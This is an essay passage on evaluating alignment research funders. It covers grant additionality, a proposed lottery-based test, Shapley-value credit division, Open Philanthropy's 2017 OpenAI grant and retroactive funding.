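Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied the same method to careers. The "Matthew effect" is Merton's name for the tendency of scientists who have had some success to have more. In the Netherlands, recent PhDs compete for early-career grants of €250,000, and the funder strictly follows the reviewers' ranking. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in a competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

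| | Just above the line | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10–16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much from later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 that excludes the first €250,000. But the first grant produced no visible jump in publications or citations. Bol and colleagues concluded that the winners' later funding success was probably not due to the money helping them do more influential research. The earlier award may have impressed reviewers, or winners may have had more time to write a good second proposal.

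Narrow losers were also less likely to apply again, though most of those who didn't had not left science or moved abroad. Among those who did apply again, 44% of the narrow winners and 25% of the narrow losers succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, and the additional applicants had also succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of the losers would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. Discouragement would then explain about 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups.

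These results make a grantee's later success weak evidence that the funder chose well. A funder who tossed a coin between two equally good applicants would find, eight years later, that the one it picked had raised twice as much money and was more likely to be a professor, and could conclude that it had an eye for talent. The same could easily happen in alignment, where a few funders read each other's grant lists and an early grant helps someone get the next one. A funder has better evidence that it chose well if researchers who neither know nor care who funded the work start to use the result.

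The first grant still seems to have changed who stayed in the competition, and so perhaps which lines of work continued. If the number of later grants is fixed, the person who stays wins grants that someone else would have won, and science as a whole may be no better off. But a funder who wants to keep an unpopular agenda alive may care a lot about which of the two stays.

A 2026 study of early-career medical grants in Britain, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found much the same. Winners went on to raise more money, but their academic output did not differ overall. But women who won a grant increased their citations and influence more than women who did not.

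Rejected applicants are also hard to follow fairly. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes a larger comparison in which people who narrowly missed a grant and later applied again had more highly cited work than those who succeeded the first time. RoRI, which studies how research works, thinks this is probably a selection effect, because rejected applicants are more likely to try again if their research has gone well in the meantime. An evaluator who followed only the near-miss applicants still visible in alignment would introduce the same bias and might conclude that grants do harm.

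### What alignment funders have recorded

Alignment funders already have much of the information such a comparison needs. The Long-Term Future Fund kept applications and asked grantees for a progress report every six months. It could also identify applications that had narrowly missed funding. *Some more marginal Long-Term Future Fund grants* (calebp, 2023) describes some of these in fictional form, each based on one to three real applications. But the fund had no strict cutoff like the Dutch one, and readers can't find out what fictional applicants went on to do.

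The fund's difficulty in judging its own grants became public in June 2024. In *Review of Past Grants*, Nicolae (2024) singled out a $100,000 grant that the fund had made to a small company in 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no trace of the game. The grant's main evaluator replied that he probably wouldn't make it again, and that the fund had made it when money was so plentiful that good projects were hard to find. In the same discussion, a member of the fund's staff agreed that it should publish more retrospective evaluation. He wrote that the fund had commissioned some but was unhappy with the results and was looking for a better way.

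He didn't explain what was wrong with the commissioned work, so it would be unfair to assume that the fund disliked the conclusions. The evaluators may have known too little about the research, or they may have lacked information and had to make uncertain judgements, as happened in Sempere's review. If a funder sets the questions and scoring rules beforehand and is still disappointed by an evaluation, outsiders can see whether the problem was the method or the conclusions.

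Talent programmes, which train people for careers in AI safety, are the only part of the field whose evaluations anyone has surveyed systematically. In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety checked what 17 of these programmes publish. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their main claims, two published caveats beside their headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. One programme, AI Safety Camp, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the estimate least favourable to the programme.

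The specialist checked only public documents, and some evaluation happens in private. A staff member at MATS, one of the largest programmes, said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. He also suspected that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while richer programmes had less need to. That may explain the pattern, but it gives donors little reassurance, because it would mean that organisations are evaluated in public mainly when funders doubt them.

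MATS publishes more data than most, and its figures show why asking participants isn't enough. In one of its surveys, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" and "probably" express very different degrees of confidence, and people may be generous to a programme that helped them. 30% of alumni also said that they would have taken part without a stipend. The stipend may have made little difference to them, though mentors and colleagues could still have mattered. People that determined might well have entered the field without the programme.

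Even a rigorous study of these programmes would provide little evidence about heterodox agendas. A programme succeeds if its graduates do useful work they would not otherwise have done, and most of them join agendas that already exist. Its staff also have to ask whether an employer would have found someone equally good for the same job. That question doesn't arise for an idea that nobody else takes seriously, because no employer is hiring for it. But the programmes and the research funders have similar records of whom they accepted and whom they nearly accepted, so they could use the same kind of test.

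### A test that a funder could begin now

The following design would fit a funder that makes a hundred or so small grants a year.

1. The funder registers every application that it accepts or nearly accepts, before anyone knows how the work will turn out. Several outside researchers mark which proposals are heterodox.
2. The grantmaker writes down each project's chance of success, and what will probably happen without the grant: another funder, unpaid work, a delay, a smaller project or nothing.
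3. The funder fixes the outcomes and the dates. After two years, an evaluator could ask whether the applicant had spent at least six months on the proposed work, whoever paid for it. After eight years, the question could be whether researchers with no connection to the funder use the result.
4. The funder pays for the clearly strong applications and turns down the clearly weak ones as usual, then draws lots among the borderline ones.
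5. Outsiders who don't know who won the draw find out what each applicant did, and score it.

The two-year question is the most useful to start with. If 90% of the lottery winners and 50% of the losers did the proposed work, the additionality of the borderline grants, on this simple count, would be (90 − 50) ÷ 90, or 44%. The experiment still works if another funder pays a loser, because the grantmaker wants to measure the effect of its grants given what other funders do. The grantmaker can also compare the results with the predictions in step 2 to learn whether its staff can tell which applicants need the money.

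With about 20 winners and 20 losers, the funder would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, although its estimate could still be off by 26 points either way. Finding out whether grants increase the chance of mainstream adoption is much harder. If they raised it from 1% to 2%, the study would need about 2,300 winners and 2,300 losers. Even several funders working together could not collect that many soon, and the results would come years after the decisions they were meant to inform.

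So the test can measure additionality well before it can measure success. Funders could also use it to check whether unpopular agendas are less likely to find another funder, by comparing additionality for heterodox and conventional proposals. This would take a larger sample, since each type needs its own winners and losers, and funders might have to pool their results.

Many grantmakers will dislike the lottery. The MATS staff member objected that very advanced AI may be only a few years away, so each cohort matters too much to admit weaker people on purpose. How much a lottery would lose depends on how well reviewers can rank applicants of similar quality. A senior researcher's later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers differed from the initial ones with a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. If those changes were independent and roughly normal, a person who first scored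 half a point above another had only about a 60% chance of getting the higher rating later. Drawing lots between two such people would lose little. A funder who still objects can skip the lottery and follow the near-misses it has already turned down, which gives weaker evidence but withholds no money from anyone.

A more serious objection is that borderline grants may not be the ones that matter. Someone who works on another training programme said that his organisation runs it mainly for the best three of about 15 participants, who often achieve more than the rest together. Neither a lottery nor a comparison near the funding cutoff includes those three. The specialist who checked the programmes replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both claims are plausible, and the difference matters greatly to a funder that expects one grant in a hundred to make up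 for the others. The funder could ask other funders to record in confidence whether they would have funded its strongest applications. This would measure one alternative to the grant, funding from elsewhere, without denying anyone money.

Losing a lottery may also affect people differently from an ordinary rejection. Bol and colleagues suggest telling near-winners how close they came, so that they don't give up. Losers who know they lost only by chance might persist more often, and the test would then understate how much grants under the old system changed what was done.

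Privacy limits what the funder can publish. Applicants give their details to get money, so the funder should ask on the application form whether it may also use those details for research, and should find out what it may lawfully do with older records. Even if the evaluator publishes only totals, as Sempere did, readers in a field this small may guess who the applicants are. Some applicants will refuse. If the funder asks before the draw, their refusals can't depend on who wins, but the results may not apply to them.

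Cost is the smallest obstacle to outside evaluation. A commenter on *Review of Past Grants* suggested spending 2% of the grant budget on it. A fund giving $1 million a year would then spend $60,000 to review three years of grants. For the Long-Term Future Fund, 2% would have been $100,000 to $120,000 a year.

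## Dividing credit among funders, researchers and adopters

A funder can estimate its additionality carefully and still claim too much, because other people also made the result possible and can do the same calculation. Suppose a funder pays a researcher, the researcher develops a method, and a laboratory puts it to use. The method does 12 units of good but would have done none if any of the three had been missing. Each can truthfully say that the world would have lost 12 units without them, so their claims add up to 36.

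A funder, a researcher and an adopter can each be right about their own counterfactual impact, but it is a mistake to add their claims together or compare one claim with the cost of a single party's work. Sempere's *Shapley values* gives an example in which saving a life requires a charity, an evaluator who recommends it, a writer who makes it popular and a donor. If each spends $5,000, each can report having saved a life for $5,000, although saving another life the same way would cost $20,000.

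Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total impact. A funder's impact is 0 if a backup funder would have paid instead. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so on this measure neither gets credit for it. The same problem arises with harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy and release a dangerous language model, where the first release does all the damage. Each person's counterfactual harm is 0, because the other nine would have released the model anyway.

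### Counting the orders

The Shapley value, which averages what a party adds over every order of joining, always divides exactly the whole:

Shapley value = sum of what a party adds in each order ÷ number of orders.

A funder, a researcher and a laboratory can join a project in six orders. The project produces nothing until all three have joined, so whoever joins last adds its full value of 12 and the others add 0. Each is last in two of the six orders, so each gets an average credit of 12 × 2 ÷ 6 = 4.

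Adding a backup funder who would have paid makes four parties, who can join in 24 orders. The result appears as soon as the researcher, the laboratory and either funder have joined.

- The funder who paid completes the result only by joining third, after the researcher and the laboratory and before the backup funder. The researcher and the laboratory can come in either order, so this happens in 2 of the 24 orders, and the funder gets 12 × 2 ÷ 24 = 1. The backup funder gets 1 for the same reason.
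- The researcher completes the result by joining last, which happens in 6 orders, or by joining third after the laboratory and one funder, which happens in 4. That makes 10 orders, so the researcher gets 12 × 10 ÷ 24 = 5. The laboratory also gets 5.

| | Counterfactual impact, one funder | Shapley value, one funder | Counterfactual impact, with a backup | Shapley value, with a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
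| Funder who paid | 12 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup funder | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| Researcher | 12 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Laboratory | 12 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 36 | 12 | 24 | 12 |

With three interchangeable funders, each would get only 0.4. A typical alignment funder's share of the credit for a success should therefore have fallen since 2015 as more funders entered the field, even if its grants are just as good.

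In practice, nobody knows whether a backup funder existed. If there was a 40% chance that one did, the original funder's expected counterfactual impact is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, and its expected Shapley value is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8.

Funders, researchers and adopters can divide credit only for the benefit that would not have come anyway. In the earlier example of an idea with a two-year lead, that was 12 of the 60 units of benefit over ten years. A funder with a one-third share should therefore get credit for 4 units, a third of the 12, rather than the 20 it would get from dividing all 60.

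### Sempere's case for Shapley values

In 2019 Sempere argued that people in effective altruism should use Shapley values instead of counterfactual impact. Shapley values are the only way to divide credit so that the shares add up to the total, parties who contribute the same get the same share, a party who never adds anything gets nothing, and each party's share of a two-step project is the sum of its shares of the steps.

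He also thought that Shapley values lead to better decisions. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they could fund project P, which needs the full $2,000 and does 15 units of good, or each could fund a separate, smaller project that does 10 units. If Alice expects Bob to give to P, her gift to P has a counterfactual impact of 15, which beats 10. Bob reasons the same way, and together they do 15 units of good when they could have done 20. Their Shapley values for P are only 7.5 each, so if they used those instead, they would choose the smaller projects.

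This example is slightly unfair to counterfactual reasoning. If Alice expects Bob to fund a smaller project, she'll fund one too, because giving to P would achieve nothing. Counterfactual reasoning can leave them stuck with the worse outcome, but it doesn't have to, and they could avoid it by talking to each other.

Suppose that Bob has already given his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. If Alice joins him, the world gets 15 more units, and if she funds a smaller project it gets 10. Her Shapley values are still 7.5 and 10, so if she followed them she would choose the smaller project and waste Bob's money. David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* called Shapley values the indisputably correct way to think about joint work, and a commenter replied that they have this problem when others have already made their decisions.

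The same commenter also imagined three teams that could each try to make a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each attempt costs 2, and a vaccine is worth 8 in total, however many teams succeed.

| Teams that try | Chance of a vaccine | Expected value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 |

If all three teams try, they share an expected gain of 1, so each has a Shapley value of a third. Because that is more than zero, all three go ahead, even though the last team adds 1 unit and costs 2. Another participant replied that a team would compare its share with what it could gain from other work, not with zero. This helps only if at least one team has something better to do.

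Manheim eventually agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool for choosing what to fund, and edited his post. But he thought that telling people to estimate counterfactuals better didn't help, because it leaves open how they should cooperate when each one's best choice depends on what the others do. He has a point about large funders, who can't treat everyone else's plans as fixed. Still, a funder considering a proposal needs to know what will happen with and without its money, and it can't learn that from a fair division of past credit.

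### Who counts as a party

The shares also depend on whom the evaluator counts. In the example with one funder, they could change if the researcher worked for the laboratory, or if the researcher were a team of six people, all of them necessary.

| How the evaluator counts | Parties | Funder's share of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher and laboratory together | 2 | 6 |
| Researcher and laboratory separately | 3 | 4 |
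| Six researchers and a laboratory | 8 | 1.5 |

The funder's share varies fourfold between the rows, even though the work is the same in each. Sempere recognized this problem himself, using an imagined case in which an Indian state vaccinates people and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in 500,000 more people. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations at $0.40 each if the government counts as one party, but about 45,000 at $2.20 each if it counts as ten agencies that all have to cooperate. The charity is more cost-effective than the government either way, but this need not hold in other cases.

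An evaluator also has to decide whether people who did nothing count as parties. The backup funder in the table gets 1 unit without having spent any money. If the evaluator treats the backup funder as background instead, the funder who paid gets nothing and the researcher and laboratory get 6 each. Likewise, Leibniz gets half the credit for calculus if he counts as a party, but if he is background, Newton gets credit only for how much earlier he developed it.

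There may be no correct list of parties, but two evaluators can agree on one before they see how it divides the credit. Readers can reasonably object if a funder counts itself as one party but counts a rival foundation's five departments separately.

### Benefits that come all at once

Donors often judge a charity by what its last few grants achieved and assume the next will achieve about the same. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, call this "myopic marginalism". It works for mosquito nets, since one more net does about as much good as the one before. It fails when benefits are lumpy, arriving only once enough people or money are in place.

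They give the example of a farmer who wants to clear heavy rocks from her field, each of which takes two people to move. If she judged by what the first worker achieved alone, she would conclude that workers are useless and hire nobody. Their main case is harmful customs such as footbinding, which lasted about a thousand years in China and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. A charity that persuades families one at a time may seem to achieve nothing, or even leave those families worse off, until one more family makes the minority large enough to end the custom.

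Shapley values are easy to apply to the rocks, because the farmer knows that it takes two people. They are much less useful for the customs, because calculating them requires a donor to know what every possible group could achieve, including how many families it takes to reach the tipping point. Côté and Steuwer think donors rarely know this and can't easily find out, since past cases are few and may not be similar enough.

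Research can be lumpy, as can efforts to reduce poverty and oppression. Suppose a company can't use an alignment method until five separate problems have been solved, and a different funder pays for each solution. Nobody uses the results of the first four grants until the fifth is complete, so the fifth seems responsible for the whole success. Once the company has adopted the method, an evaluator can see that all five solutions were needed and give each funder a fifth of the credit. Before then, nobody knows whether the method needs five solutions or fifty, or whether it will work at all.

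A defender of heterodox agendas can draw some support from this. Côté and Steuwer argue that if a test is good at detecting one kind of benefit and bad at detecting another, a poor result is not much evidence that the second kind is missing. An agenda with no visible results after four grants may therefore be better than it looks. But an agenda that will never work would look the same, and there are probably many more of those. Côté and Steuwer accept that a donor may reasonably prefer causes with solid evidence, and deny only that everyone has to.

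### What being early adds

People who funded an idea before it was popular often feel they deserve more credit than those who came later. Their possible reasons are that they took more risk, that nobody else would have paid, and that their grant persuaded others to join.

If an idea needed both early and late money to succeed, the early funder doesn't deserve extra credit just because its money was more likely to be wasted. Risk does affect how much each success costs. Suppose an early grant of $100,000 has a 5% chance of leading to an adopted idea, while a later grant of $1 million, made after good results, has a 50% chance. Both funders spend an average of $2 million per success, although the late funder spent ten times as much on the successful project. An early funder with failed grants can fairly ask people to include them in the cost of its success, but a funder that made one early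 grant and got lucky spent only $100,000.

An early funder gets more credit if nobody else would have funded the work. In the example, removing the backup funder raises the early funder's share from 1 unit to 4. But early funders may overlook people who would have paid a little later. Suppose the backup funder would have come forward after a year, halfway through the group's two-year lead. Only the early funder could have paid for the first year's 6 units, so it gets a third of them, which is 2. Either funder could have paid for the other 6, so the early funder gets a twelfth of those, which is 0.5, for a total of 2.5 units.

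An early grant can also attract later funders by showing that somebody took the idea seriously. In Sempere's example, a charity commits $1 million to mosquito nets, which leads a foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as good. The charity's counterfactual impact is $1.2 million and the foundation's is $400,000. These add up to $1.6 million, which is $200,000 more than the two spent on nets. Their Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000. If the foundation would otherwise have spent its money equally well, the charity would get no credit for attracting it.

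Early funders are likely to overrate how much their grants attract later funding. Later funders may have read the same papers and decided independently. They may also have diverted the money from an equally good alignment project, much as applicants who narrowly won the Dutch grant competition went on to win later grants that others could have had. If later funders follow early grants without checking, they will also follow the bad ones.

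An early funder doesn't deserve extra credit just for being first. It can say that nothing would have happened without its grant, but the last funder can say the same if its grant was also necessary.

### Credit for a result and evidence of judgement

The credit a funder deserves for a result can be unrelated to the evidence that it chose well. Suppose a proposal is so good that two competent funders would both have paid for it. Each gets 1 of the 12 units of credit, although both judged the proposal correctly. Another funder picks at random from proposals that everybody else rejected, and when one of them succeeds, that funder gets 4 units. A funder's Shapley value is higher when nobody else was willing to pay, and funders with poor judgement are often in that position.

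A success that a funder picks from its own record is very weak evidence of good judgement, as the earlier example of two funders with the same list showed. A success is better evidence if somebody chose the grant for review before its outcome was known. If a good judge's grants succeed 4% of the time and randomly chosen ones 2% of the time, a grant picked for review this way is twice as likely to succeed if the funder is a good judge as it is if the funder chooses at random.

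A successful grant is better evidence of a funder's judgment if it succeeded for the reason the funder gave. If a funder pays for a conference on ethics and two participants invent a useful algorithm during an unrelated conversation there, the funder may deserve credit for the algorithm, but this doesn't show that the funder is good at identifying promising work on algorithms.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

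In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and in June Christiano's team published the paper that brought human feedback to deep learning. A reader could easily conclude from the timing that Open Philanthropy paid for RLHF.

The stated purpose of the grant was mainly to form a partnership with OpenAI. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed something broader, and the grant was for general support at $10 million a year for three years. In return, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, would oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought the money alone would probably do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky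 planned to encourage alignment research in general, and the page does not mention human feedback. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the record kept by the foundation that gave the money, describes the grant the same way.

A commenter on Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) wrote that he would be very pleasantly surprised if Open Philanthropy's grant had paid for a good safety programme that OpenAI could not otherwise have funded. But in that case, he added, Open Philanthropy would have badly misdescribed its reasons for the grant.

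The dates also make it unlikely that the grant led to the paper, which appeared three months later. Three of the six researchers worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, which the grant did not fund. Christiano and colleagues thanked both companies for their support but did not mention an outside donor. The experiments did not need a large grant either. The researchers estimated that training a program on one Atari game took about $25 of computing and $36 of human labour at the American minimum wage. Salaries and failed attempts would have cost far more, but OpenAI was already paying its staff.

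The grant mattered more to OpenAI as a whole. If Open Philanthropy's money arrived in equal yearly installments, it made up 30% of OpenAI's income in 2017 and 20% in 2018. OpenAI's 2017 tax return, its *Form 990*, lists contributions of $13.8 million in 2016 and $33.2 million in 2017. Siviq, which compiles such returns, gives revenue of $50.0 million and spending of $51.5 million for 2018, and its figures imply spending of about $28.7 million in 2017.

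OpenAI had large donors besides Open Philanthropy. Cause IQ's *Program areas at OpenAI* lists $16.0 million from YC Org, a charity connected with the start-up investor Y Combinator, in that charity's 2017 tax year. Elon Musk, the largest backer at the time, testified that he gave roughly $38 million in all, as reported in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI (2024) says the non-profit raised under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Open Philanthropy's $30 million would be about a fifth of the combined total.

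It is harder to say whether other donors would have replaced the money. Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, later reviewed messages from the period and talked to Karnofsky. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", which must be right, since OpenAI had already been operating for over a year. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of funding and set up its for-profit company before 2019, or else the other donors might have given more. He recalled that Sam Altman, who was seeking the money for OpenAI, was relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined.

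Moskovitz has a reason to play down the grant's effect, because many people in his circle now think OpenAI has been bad for the world. In the discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, another participant argued that the money could have mattered a good deal. He supposed that each $1 million OpenAI spent on research had a separate 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract investors. A $30 million grant would then raise the chance of success from zero to 26% if OpenAI had no other money, or from 63% to 73% if it already had $100 million. He agreed that the effect must be small if OpenAI could get much more money elsewhere.

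Moskovitz replied that OpenAI's founding donors had promised up to $1 billion, which it should have been able to draw on. But most of that money never came. Musk stopped his regular donations in 2017, and Altman recalled having "an extremely short runway of cash", as quoted in The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). In 2018 OpenAI raised only half of its $100 million target. Altman was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Musk, so he had a reason to stress the damage, but the tax returns fit his account. By Siviq's figures, OpenAI's assets exceeded its debts by only $7.1 million at the end of 2017. If it had raised $10 million less that year and spent the same, its debts would have exceeded its assets, and it would have had to cut spending or find another donor fairly quickly.

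Open Philanthropy deserves some credit for keeping OpenAI going from 2017 to 2020, though how much depends on how easily OpenAI could have found the money elsewhere. Some of this credit extends to the language-model work on RLHF in 2018 and 2019, which OpenAI paid for out of the same budget. Open Philanthropy deserves almost no credit for the June 2017 paper. If the paper would have appeared without the grant, Open Philanthropy's Shapley value is 0, because it added nothing regardless of the order in which the parties joined. If there was a 10% chance that the grant was necessary, and the parties were Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and DeepMind, Open Philanthropy would get a tenth of a third, or about 3%, of the credit and of any blame.

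The grant is better evidence of Open Philanthropy's judgement about how important OpenAI would become. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on risk. That now looks very perceptive. Open Philanthropy identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading organisations largely on the advice of its technical advisers, who included two of the paper's authors, Christiano and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed that both worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. So the advisers deserve part of the credit for the forecast, and these two also had an interest in the grant.

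The grant succeeded by Open Philanthropy's own test if the partnership changed what OpenAI did. Open Philanthropy planned to review this after three years but does not seem to have published the review. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that a board member's influence is hard to establish. RLHF's later success can't show whether the grant succeeded, because Open Philanthropy was not paying for RLHF.

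### Paying after the result

Retroactive funding avoids one of these difficulties by paying for work after people can see whether it succeeded. A funder announces that it will reward useful results, and researchers or investors pay for the work in the hope of a reward. In one version, an investor funds the research at the start by buying an impact certificate, a claim to the credit for the project, from the researcher. If the project succeeds, a funder buys the certificate from the investor, and if it fails, the investor loses the money.

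Under retroactive funding, the reward for a success has to be large enough to cover the failures. If a project costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of success, an investor breaks even on average only if a success earns $2 million. If the investor has to wait eight years and could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the reward has to be about $4.3 million. This makes retroactive funding awkward for heterodox agendas, which often take a long time to catch on.

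Rewarding proven results pays lucky investors as well as skilled ones. Suppose each project costs $100,000 and each success earns $2 million. Skilled investors pick projects with a 5% chance of success, and unskilled ones pick projects with a 2% chance. If ten skilled and 100 unskilled investors each back one project, the expected number of successes is 0.5 for the skilled group and 2 for the unskilled group, so on average four-fifths of the reward money goes to unskilled investors. But the unskilled investors lose an average of $60,000 per project, while the skilled ones break even on average. If they all keep investing, the unskilled ones will gradually run out of money or give up. Retroactive funding can therefore reward judgement over many projects, although any single reward may be for luck. However, even a skilled investor has a 36% chance of no success in 20 attempts and could easily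 run out of money before having one.

Retroactive funding also gives investors little reason to avoid harm. Suppose a $100,000 project has a 5% chance of doing $3 million of good and a 5% chance of doing $10 million of harm. The expected good is $150,000 and the expected harm is $500,000, so nobody should fund it. But if the funder pays the full $3 million for a success and charges nothing for harm, investors make an average profit of $50,000. The funder could refuse to pay for any project that was too dangerous when it began, even if it turned out well. But it would then have to judge what people should have expected at the time, which is the kind of judgement retroactive funding was supposed to make unnecessary.

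Certificates can prevent some double counting, because an investor who has sold one can no longer claim that credit, but they don't settle who should have had the credit originally. If a funder pays the researcher, the early donor and the laboratory 12 units each for a result that needed all three, it pays 36 units for a result worth 12. It would also overpay if it bought the full value of an idea that others were about to have. Paying for finished work can't change that work, so it does good only if it leads people to expect similar rewards in future or gives money to someone who will use it well.

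The funder still has to decide whether the result was good. By January 2023 RLHF was clearly a success in that companies were using it, but Christiano and Habryka disagreed about whether its early development had done more good than harm. A funder who was offered a certificate for that work would have had to choose between paying a great deal and paying nothing.
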